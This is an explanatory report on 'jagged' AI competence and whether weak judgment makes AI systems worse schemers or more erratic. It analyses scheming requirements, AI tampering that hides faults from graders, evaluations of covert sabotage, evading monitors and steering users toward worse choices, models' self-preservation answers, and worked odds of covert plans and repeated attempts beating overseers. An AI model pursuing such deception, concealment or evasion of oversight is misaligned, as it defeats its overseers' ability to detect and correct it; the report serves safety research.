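# Lopsided AI competence: does weak judgment make AI systems less adversarial or more erratic?

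## What lopsided competence is, and the two claims about it

Lopsided competence is very high skill at tasks whose results a test can check, combined with weak open-ended judgment. Many of the leading AI systems of 2026 fit this description, and people disagree about what it means for safety. Some argue that a system with weak judgment would be bad at plotting against the people in charge. Others think such a system is dangerous anyway, because it has great power and a poor sense of what it should do with that power.

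This profile is usually called jaggedness. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023. It describes how AI does some work very well and other work very badly, with little relation to how hard people find the work. Jaggedness can refer to any such unevenness, including trouble with simple visual puzzles, but this report is about the gap between AI's performance on checkable work and its judgment.

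A model that Anthropic released on November 9, 2026 shows the gap clearly. Anthropic sells it as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards. Before the release, the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language in which a computer can check every step, so people can verify that the model succeeded.

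Teams also used the same model in an exercise to write technical reports, some on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and some on rare earths. In one group 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In the system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model, Anthropic attributed part of the problem to "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz, 2026). The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and treated minor variations on existing work as new.

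Anthropic added that previous models had failed in the same way. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes a similar problem from trying the model before its launch. He asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors in the website it built, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The notes confidently explained the poems' rhythm and word choice but ignored what Auden had said about them. The model didn't catch any of these problems itself, though it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

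Older examples need more care because they may be out of date. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, describes a software engineer who asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a repair shop 50 meters away, given that he had to take his car there. They told him to walk. This happened some months before the article appeared in April 2026, and Metz notes that many weaknesses people had listed in 2024 and early 2025 were already gone. Mollick thought in November that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explained the jaggedness, and that the remaining weaknesses were harder to describe.

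### Terms

Checkable skill is ability at tasks where a test, proof or score quickly shows success or failure, such as coding or mathematics. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had not yet covered. The claimed proof was obtained via Claude and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Judgment is deciding well where no quick test exists. It includes working out what is in scope, what matters, what could go wrong, and when to stop or ask. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI held back the model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

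Deciding what matters is a less clear case, because a dispute that seems to be about judgment can be about authority. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) responds to recent AI results, including proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, by urging mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to their field and ask what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson, introducing the essay on his blog, described deciding which mathematics is interesting as a last stronghold for human mathematicians. People may be entitled to make that choice even if a model would make it well. Mollick similarly could not always tell whether his Auden website showed a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

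Scheming is strategically deceiving or undermining one's overseers to pursue a goal they do not share. Behavior is erratic when it varies from run to run, or between similar cases, in ways an observer cannot anticipate. Weak judgment need not be erratic. A model that always overrates the novelty of its ideas has poor judgment but is quite predictable. This is why researchers who repeat a task many times separate the part of the error that varies between runs from the part that stays the same.

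### Where the unevenness comes from

Much of the profile comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes the methods behind the successful ones more likely. As Metz explains, this works well in mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong and code passes or fails its test. It works less well in creative writing, philosophy and some of the sciences, where good and bad are harder to define. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good, long after the training run has ended. So the model gets far more reliably graded practice in mathematics and programming than in work that is harder to judge. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that training on verifiable rewards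 may increase jaggedness for roughly this reason, but they don't test this.

Lopsided practice would matter less if skill carried over from one task to another, as it often does in people. It does so much less reliably in AI systems, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, which quotes OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The essay describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were a bit small. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. Those models are old now, so the result is better evidence of how narrow a learned skill can be than of what current systems get wrong.

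Reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation either. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, tries to show jaggedness emerging in a tiny language model that learns by imitation. The model is trained only to predict the next move in written-out solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order.

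### Measuring it

Morris and colleagues propose a way to put a number on unevenness. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation. The result is a z-score, which counts how many standard deviations the model stands above or below people. Next, clip the z-scores at some limit C, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. This stops one wildly superhuman result from swamping the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

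J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄ is the average clipped score. An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people on every task. The highest possible value is C.

Their worked example has two tasks: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
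|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| z-score, mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z-score, visual reasoning | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the visual z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, which gives 1.50. The index for Gemini 3 Pro is 0.91, so the newer model is less lopsided by this measure. Mathematics performance hardly changed between the two models, while visual reasoning rose from below the human average to above it.

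We can conclude little about AI in general from these numbers, which Morris and colleagues present only to illustrate the method. Replacing either test could change the index completely. Models are also compared with an expert group in mathematics but with people more generally on the visual test. The maximum AIME score of 15 caps the mathematics z-score at 2.50, so a model already close to full marks there can only get "smoother" as it improves on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of about 0.47, purely because of how human scores are spread.

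The bigger problem for measuring judgment is that both tests have answer keys. A model's scores could become more even across a hundred such benchmarks without any change in its judgment. Including judgment in the index would require something like the expert grading in Anthropic's exercise, and a human baseline graded the same way. Even then, J would not show which abilities are strong and which are weak, because a system with good judgment and very poor mathematics could get the same J as one with the opposite profile. The individual z-scores, which Morris and colleagues call the jaggedness profile, would show this.

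### The two claims

Both claims compare AI systems with the same level of checkable skill. The weak-schemer claim is that a system with weaker judgment is less able to carry out a coherent plan against its overseers. The erratic-harm claim is that such a system is more likely to cause harm that nobody planned, by acting in ways that are hard to anticipate and with more confidence than its record supports.

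Morris and colleagues make versions of both claims in one paragraph. They use the term "Golem Problem" for a system that has superhuman ability in a narrow domain but lacks the common sense to operate safely. Such a system might pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences. They also note that a very jagged system may be a specialist, without the breadth to carry out complex plans across several domains on its own. It would still need people to fill its gaps, so it would arguably be less likely to escape human control than a system with even abilities. They offer no data for either idea and call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

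The paper argues that risk is lower because the system cannot manage the plan and because people will watch a system with obvious gaps more closely. It also gives a counterargument to the second reason. Users who see spectacular results in one area may overestimate the system's abilities elsewhere and trust it too much. If they do, lopsided competence could weaken the oversight that the weak-schemer claim relies on.

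Neither part is about what a system wants. A model could be ill-disposed toward its overseers but too inept to do much about it, and "less adversarial" would then describe the outcome but not the motive.

Both claims can be true at once. When Mollick tried to have Fable start a business, the same lack of judgment created a risk of harm and left the model dependent on people. He asked for at least $20,000 a year in return for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter about upcoming local government projects, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick thought the plan plausible, but he halted the experiment before launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them nothing of quality in return. This is a mild case of the erratic-harm worry, and agents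 with more access have caused worse harm. He also guessed that a few hours of human work a week might make up for what the model lacked. The weak-schemer claim rests on this kind of dependence on people.

The two claims differ on what should be measured. Whether a system can scheme depends on how good its judgment is in absolute terms, because a scheme needs a coherent plan. Blundering depends more on the gap between the system's skill and its judgment. If judgment improves slowly while checkable skill improves quickly, both dangers could grow at the same time.

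### Will it last?

The two claims will be mostly of historical interest if the unevenness soon disappears, but Helen Toner, of the policy research center CSET at Georgetown University, argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* in October 2025 that it may well persist. She gives four reasons. First, some tasks are much easier to verify than others, so reinforcement learning can improve mathematics and code while event planning lags. Second, some work depends on context that nobody can paste into a model. Her example is a colleague who manages grants through a confusing set of university portals and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Third, some settings are adversarial, with people actively trying to make the system fail, while a scientist using AI for research doesn't face this problem. Fourth, physical work is different from cognitive work, even in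 jobs that someone could mostly do over video.

The first two reasons bear most directly on judgment. Toner accepts that AI may eventually beat people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive soon. But she argues that the order in which abilities arrive matters, and that people who extrapolate smooth curves tend to overlook this order.

Opponents of this view expect the gaps to close. Some anticipate "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do whatever a human remote worker does. Others expect that once AI can automate AI research, it will fix its remaining weaknesses. Toner's clearest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a straight line runs from GPT-2 as a preschooler, through GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, to an automated AI researcher. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might improve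 its own learning until it had no relative weaknesses. The economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing".

Some evidence supports the smoothing view. The simple errors have largely gone, and Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI research inside Anthropic is running about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would. But Anthropic described the same pervasive failures of judgment in the model it released that same week. This is roughly what we would expect from Toner's first reason. Once someone turns a weakness into a test with a clear score, developers can train against it, so the weaknesses that remain are disproportionately those that nobody knows how to score. Mollick enjoys this phase of "Jagged AGI" but wonders "a bit anxiously, how long it will last". *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, highlights that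 line.

Judgment might also develop unevenly. A system could become good at predicting what its overseers will notice well before it becomes good at staying in scope or knowing when to stop, which would make it good at scheming but still prone to blunders.

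## How weak judgment could prevent coherent scheming

To deceive its overseers, an AI system would have to understand its own position, predict what people will notice, choose when to act, and avoid giving itself away over what might be many steps. The weak-schemer claim depends on how many of these abilities a system can learn from training on checkable tasks.

### What a scheme requires

*Scheming AIs* (2023), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes three requirements for a specific kind of scheming. In this kind, a model performs well in training because it expects this to bring power later, for itself or for other AI systems. First, the model must have situational awareness, meaning that it understands that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and roughly how the world works. Second, it must have a "beyond-episode goal", which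 concerns what happens after the episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to care about the results of its actions. Third, it must conclude that performing well now is a good way to gain power to pursue that goal.

Carlsmith's gut estimate of the chance of this outcome was about 25%. He was considering a model that is somewhat better than people, aware of its situation and coherently goal-directed, and that developers train with ordinary methods on varied long tasks. A lopsided system may lack the coherence this estimate assumes.

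His third condition combines modeling what overseers notice with choosing when to behave well and when to act, and a system can have one of these abilities without the other. Carrying out a scheme also takes consistency over many steps, which makes five requirements to check against what training provides.

Weak judgment gives little protection against a goal that outlasts the task, since a model can hold such a goal and be bad at pursuing it. Training on short tasks doesn't directly encourage long-term goals, and it penalizes a model that gives up reward now for later gain. Carlsmith thinks this holds for month-long episodes as well as five-minute ones, because no training process can reward a model for the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion. But he suspects that longer episodes make long-term goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant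 consequences. Developers also want models to care about some long-term consequences. A company that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade.

A model can get most of its knowledge of its situation from training on checkable tasks. An agent that works on a computer does better if it knows which tools it has and what limits apply to it, and developers can easily test whether it knows this. Carlsmith expects this awareness by default in advanced systems that do real tasks with live access to the internet.

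Training teaches a model some of what it would need to know about its overseers to scheme against them. If graders mark down every fault they find, the model gets steady feedback about which faults they catch. But this feedback comes from ordinary graders under ordinary conditions, and a scheme might also have to go undetected by an investigator who comes back months later with better tools.

Choosing when to act is mostly a matter of judgment. The system has to estimate its chances, weigh them against what it would lose, and distinguish a real opportunity from a trap. It can't practice on real attempts that are scored afterward, and if it is caught it may not get another try. Carlsmith points out that many people could pursue their goals better with a billion dollars or the presidency, yet few start companies or run for office, because seeking power requires sacrifices and often fails. A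 system that humans can still overpower must likewise decide whether seeking power is worth the risk.

Carlsmith contrasts flexible planning with "sphex-ish" behavior, named after a wasp with rigid routines, which looks purposeful but consists of brittle rules of thumb that fail when circumstances change. In his example, AlphaStar, a program DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, adapts well enough to win, but it would have to be far more goal-directed to play well *because* it had calculated that playing well would bring it power later. He suggests that more advanced systems may be similar, so that scheming would take more goal-directedness than the tasks they learn in training.

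This is the closest Carlsmith comes to the weak-schemer claim, and he doesn't press it. People also live largely by habit and gut instinct, yet they still seek power. He does think that scheming might hurt a model's performance. Someone who hates factory farming but takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities will probably do the work worse than someone who enjoys it, however hard they try. If a model's values and skills are just as hard to separate, pretending could lower its reward, and training would then push against the pretense.

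### Short tasks and long strategies

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that AI will excel at short-term work but have much less of an advantage in long-range strategy. Short-term work, as they use the term, is work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. But nobody can confidently assess a strategy set by the head of a company or country until it has played out.

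Their main reason is that the world becomes unpredictable beyond some horizon. Sophisticated weather models far outperform simple ones over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until a simple baseline does about as well. They expect the same pattern for plans that involve many people over many years. They also argue that such plans are hard to learn. If each action carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of getting a useful training signal falls exponentially with the number of actions.

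Even a successful long-term AI would face people with powerful short-term AI. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the all-AI firm would have a decisive advantage. As evidence, they cite Swedish army test scores. Chief executives of large companies averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much.

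Some of this is out of date. They could write in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but it has since become a main source of AI systems' skill at tasks whose results can be checked. AI systems can also work for much longer without help. That weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because a long software project still counts as short-term in their sense if tests can show whether it worked.

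Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that AI's comparative advantage probably would be in well-scoped, short-term decisions, but that he didn't find this very reassuring. He thought the Swedish data showed almost nothing, since cognitive ability has many forms and executives also rely heavily on experience. His larger point was that an AI could use short-term skill against its overseers without any talent for strategy.

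Suppose an AI that is average or poor at long-term planning writes code for a business. The owner can grade the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its choices, or by running it and seeing what happens in the first hour. Running code is usually the better test of whether it works, so competition pushes owners toward grading by outcomes. But this also rewards code that makes the outcome *look* good, for example by hiding signs of trouble. The AI can do this without a long-term plan, because each piece of tampering is rewarded within the task.

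The AI can acquire a long horizon when the owner tries to fix the problem. The owner discovers some of the tampering weeks later and adds it to the training data as an example of what not to do. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn not to tamper in ways that people eventually catch. In the second case, the owner has extended the AI's concerns to everything the later checks cover. Christiano's wild guess was a 40% chance of a significant problem like this if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. He also described a route close to Carlsmith's, in which a model with some long-term goal behaves well to stop training from changing that goal. He noted that this could happen even if the model's long-range reasoning was worse than a person's.

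Edelman answered that covering up tampering almost perfectly sounds very difficult even for a superhuman system. Some of the damage would come to light, and businesses would have good reason to respond because they would bear much of the cost. Christiano agreed that AI wouldn't be so good at tampering until someone trained it to be, but he thought companies would be tempted to train away the visible cases and carry on. They disagree partly about how institutions would respond and partly about whether many small acts of concealment can add up to a large one.

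### The arithmetic of long plans

A simple model shows why adding them up is hard. Suppose that a plan has n steps, that the system slips on each step with probability s, and that it notices and repairs a fraction r of its slips before they matter. If any unrepaired slip ruins the plan, then

P(success) = [1 − s(1 − r)]ⁿ

If each step is 98% reliable and no slips are repaired, a plan of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the system repairs nine slips in ten, the chance of an unrepaired slip at each step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the plan succeeds about 82% of the time.

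| Steps | No slips repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 37% |

The 98% figure is illustrative. The model also assumes that every step is equally risky, that slips are independent and that repairs are free. In practice many slips are harmless, so the table understates the plan's chance of success. Slips may also cluster in a few runs. If 2% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest are flawless, the average reliability per step is still 98%, but 98% of plans succeed. On the other hand, overseers may grow more suspicious as the plan goes on, and repairs can leave traces, both of which would make success less likely.

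Lopsided competence matters most for r, the share of slips that the system repairs. When a programmer's code breaks, a failing test shows the error. In a covert plan, the slip that matters may be making somebody suspicious, and no test detects that. The model that built Mollick's Auden website fixed the site's flaws only after he pointed them out, and a schemer can't ask its overseers for that kind of help.

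The number of steps matters as much. At 98% reliability per step, a ten-step plan works 82% of the time even if the system corrects none of its mistakes, so a system with poor judgment could still carry out a harmful plan if its overseers left open one that took only a few steps.

### Many copies instead of foresight

Developers can run many copies of the same model, so a system might make up for poor planning with repeated attempts. If ten copies each try a plan with a 13% chance of success, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%.

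This ignores what happens after a failure. Suppose the copies try one after another, and each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the overseers, who then stop all of them. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that one eventually succeeds is p / [p + d(1 − p)]. When p is 13%, this comes to about 23% if overseers notice half of the failures and about 60% if they notice only one in ten. If they notice every failure, repetition doesn't help and the chance stays at 13%.

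Trial and error can replace foresight where failures do little harm to the system's plans and nobody sees them. A system can search this way for a mathematical proof, or for a software flaw if it has a private copy of the software. It can't keep retrying on a suspicious colleague, who will remember the first attempt. It is also generous to assume that attempts are independent, because copies of one model share its blind spots. If a plan fails because of something they all overlook, later attempts will fail for the same reason.

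Several systems might also divide a scheme between them. Carlsmith imagines a GPT-6 that cannot escape human control but leaves a flaw in some code for GPT-8 to exploit. If the two had different goals, GPT-6 would have to trust a system that may not exist yet to help it in return, and Carlsmith doubts that systems only somewhat better than people could make such bargains. He worries more that models with similar training will have similar values and so won't need a bargain. No single model would then have to carry out the whole plan, but each would still have to recognize which actions help.

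### Does useful science already require goals?

Another challenge to the weak-schemer claim is that people won't be satisfied for long with systems that can't pursue goals. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue that any AI able to do novel science on the scale of curing cancer will already be pursuing goals. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI.

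The argument starts from the fact that nobody can list the actions that lead to a cure, so people have to specify the task by its outcome. The AI will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. A batch of steel may fail its tests, or the project may need a skill that the AI doesn't have. Planning a response to every possible obstacle would take an enormous amount of computation and still fail against a new kind of obstacle. It is much more efficient for the AI to keep pursuing the same outcome and work out a new route whenever it meets an obstacle.

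Barnett and Gillen call such a system approximately consequentialist. They define a consequentialist goal using mutual information (MI), a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

MI(early actions; goal achieved | later state of the world) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. In other words, once you know how things turned out, learning what the system did along the way tells you almost nothing more about whether it met its goal. The system doesn't have to be superintelligent or pursue the goal optimally. It only has to keep finding ways around obstacles about as hard as those it has already overcome.

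Barnett and Gillen exempt easier work such as writing relatively simple code, which they think an AI could do while being safe. Such an AI would lack other skills, including designing novel experiments and working out new theories from data. The systems of 2026 don't clearly fit either category. Barnett and Gillen list proving Fermat's Last Theorem among their examples of large scientific projects, and AI has now solved famous open problems in mathematics. Yet the technical reports in Anthropic's exercise scored poorly for feasibility. In mathematics, a checker can reject bad steps, so a system can make a lot of progress by searching. Success there is weaker evidence of the general persistence their argument depends on.

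A system can pursue a goal without scheming, since the goal may be the one the developer intended and may end with the task. Barnett and Gillen argue separately that we should expect the wrong goals, because training a model on its behavior leaves many possible goals open. Even without that argument, their other argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on weak judgment. A system that could foresee problems with a research plan and notice dead ends would be much more useful to scientists, but it would also repair more of its slips in a covert plan. Developers have strong reasons to build such a system, so the protection from weak judgment will probably shrink as AI improves.

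### What the evaluations found

Tests of scheming ability give some support to the idea that models are better at short deceptions than long ones. For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness at Google DeepMind, on models from 2024 and 2025 including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the stealth tests, each model had an official task, a secret side task and some form of oversight. In the awareness tests, it had to discover and deal with facts about its own setup that it had not been told. Each model tried each test 50 times.

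The tests were meant to show that these models could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if they tried. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that such harm would require both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person, so they would judge a model incapable of it if it passed fewer than 80% of the tests of either kind. The models passed two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven awareness tests, well below the threshold for each.

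The models did best in a short interaction with one person. Participants chose between two job candidates with help from an assistant that secretly tried to make them pick the worse one. They chose wrongly 56% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 46% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 35% when a human researcher played the assistant, though these differences were not statistically significant. With a neutral assistant or none, they chose wrongly about 3% of the time.

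By contrast, no model succeeded in 50 attempts when it had to sabotage a user's plans over several steps and then hide the evidence. Average scores were below 20 out of 100, compared with 76 for the top humans. Most models consistently found the information they needed to understand their situation, but they did poorly at using it to carry out a complete cover-up. The weak-schemer claim predicts this pattern, but the human comparison included only five people, and the models are now old.

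Newer models appear to be better at scheming. In 2025, Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared newer models from each major provider with older ones and reached the conclusion in its title. The SHADE-Arena benchmark tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Success rose from 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a comment in a forum discussion with Needham, who researches whether models can recognize tests. *AutoHoney*, a 2026 paper on testing models in real codebases, describes models as approaching levels of awareness, stealth and autonomy at which they may be able to scheme.

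Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, includes a threshold for stealth and situational awareness as a "tracked capability level". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, explains that this kind of level marks significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches the threshold triggers a risk assessment.

All of this concerns ability. Phuong and colleagues told their models to be stealthy or to break rules, so their results don't show what the models would do by choice. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research codebases, with planted opportunities to misbehave. The models did not scheme unprompted. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the instructions gave them a hidden goal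 or strongly encouraged them to act as independent agents. They rarely suspected a test, and when they did, it was usually because of these instructions rather than the codebase.

The good result in the honeypots therefore isn't evidence for the weak-schemer claim. A model may pass up an opportunity because it doesn't want to take it, even if it could. It's also possible for a model that fails at stealth to intend to try again. Anyone who relies on inability alone has to keep checking for it, because it can disappear with the next model.

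A model can also recognize that it is being tested and still judge poorly how to respond. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes Gemini taking undesired actions in tests it had correctly identified as contrived, often because it treated the setting as a puzzle that called for an unconventional solution.

### The rash schemer

Besides making a scheme fail, weak judgment could make a system attempt a scheme that a system with better judgment would put off. If success would bring a gain G and failure a loss L, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above L / (G + L). If the gain is four times the loss, this threshold is 20%. A system whose 100-step plan has a 13% chance of success should therefore wait. But if it wrongly believes that it repairs nine in ten of its slips, it will estimate its chance at 82% and go ahead.

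The rule-breaking test in Phuong and colleagues' study shows something similar on a small scale. Models doing customer support could resolve tickets faster by breaking rules, at the risk of a penalty if a check caught them. They sometimes broke the rules, but mostly scored lower than a simple program that followed every rule. They lost points to both penalties and inefficient work.

Carlsmith also considers a schemer with false beliefs. A model might behave well in training because it wrongly believes this will protect its goals. He finds some versions of this less worrying, because training changes the model's goals anyway. He observes that most writing on AI alignment assumes systems with accurate beliefs and rational strategies. An irrational schemer departs from that assumption, though this may be a natural departure for a lopsided system.

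Rash attempts at scheming would give people warning, perhaps while systems were still weak enough to stop, but they could do damage first. In the 100-step example, the attempts that fail reach about step 35 on average before the mistake that ends them, and some of the earlier steps may be irreversible. The warning is also useful only if people recognize the attempt as a scheme. When a system often blunders, its overseers can explain almost anything it does as an innocent mistake, and they may fix the immediate fault without asking whether there was a plan behind it.

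If such attempts then became rarer or stopped, it would be hard to tell whether newer models had better intentions or had learned to wait. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reported that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, and that this is why people can use models to monitor other models. But it added that models are already quite aware of their situation, so if they did become schemers, it would be hard even to measure how well aligned they were.

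## Are the failures scattered or consistent?

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess theory", that entities behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. If this is true of AI, a very capable system that goes wrong is more likely to act senselessly than to pursue a goal of its own with superhuman persistence. Such a system would be bad at scheming but could still cause accidents.

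*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes his first test, a small survey. Four people drew up a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous humans and human institutions. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence. Nobody told them the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organizations alike, the smarter one group thought an entity was, the less coherent the other group generally thought it was.

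This is evidence about what a few people think coherence means. The instructions asked how well one fixed goal could explain an entity's behavior, which favors simple things, since a thermostat is easier to describe that way than Google. They also asked how far the entity was from undermining itself, which is a separate question. In the discussion under *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a LessWrong post, one commenter granted that a nematode may be more coherent than a human, but said a young civilization of orcas would still be much safer with nematodes as neighbors than with humans.

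### Splitting the error in two

Hägele and colleagues, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into a consistent part and a scattered part:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is the scattered share of the total, summed over all the questions in a test:

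error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Suppose three systems estimate a number. One always misses by +2, another misses by +2 or −2 at random, and a third by +1 or +3 at random.

| Misses | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| +2 or −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| +1 or +3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The systems in the top two rows are equally inaccurate, but one always misses by +2, so anyone who had watched it could correct it by subtracting 2. The measure ignores the size of the errors, so a system that missed by +0.002 or −0.002 at random would also score 1.

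Software has no average answer in this sense, so for coding tasks Hägele and colleagues record whether each unit test (a small automatic check of the code) passes or fails. If a test passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, so a test that passes in 24 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.8.

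Over many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failed test would pass if run again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) contrasts an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Both have the same accuracy, but error-incoherence is 0 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second.

For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure compares probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

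error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the distribution that puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the model's distribution in one attempt, and f̄ is an average over the attempts (a normalized geometric mean). The D(y ‖ f̄) term corresponds to squared bias, and the other term is the variance. Using squared differences between probabilities instead gave much the same results.

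### What the team tested

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. These models date from 2025, and the systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so the numbers may not apply to current systems even if the pattern does.

Two of the tests were GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The team asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, three times per set, so an answer that changed with the examples counted as scattered. They also let the frontier models give a probability for each option, because having to pick one letter might have made them guess at random.

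The coding test was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software issues. An agent worked on each issue for up to an hour or 250 messages. The models also answered a set of safety questions on topics such as self-preservation and whether they would accept changes to their training goals.

In the last experiment, the team trained small models to imitate an optimizer, an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. They wanted to see whether models, as they get larger, learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, far fewer than commercial systems.

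### Longer work and more scattered errors

In every setting, errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On SWE-bench, o4-mini's errors were relatively scattered at the start and became more so slowly, while o3-mini's were the least scattered at the start and became more so fastest. When the team asked Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, it switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt. The team chose this example because it was one of the most variable in the set.

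Some of this is unsurprising. A commenter on RobertM's post objected that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the scattered share of failures must rise unless deliberate misconduct rises too. That doesn't quite follow, because honest mistakes can also be consistent. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time, and a hard enough question could lead every attempt to the same mistake.

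A more serious worry is that models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty rather than length could explain the scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they also split the attempts at each question by median length and compared the two halves. Short and long attempts had similar average accuracy, but errors were substantially more scattered among the long ones, on both GPQA and SWE-bench.

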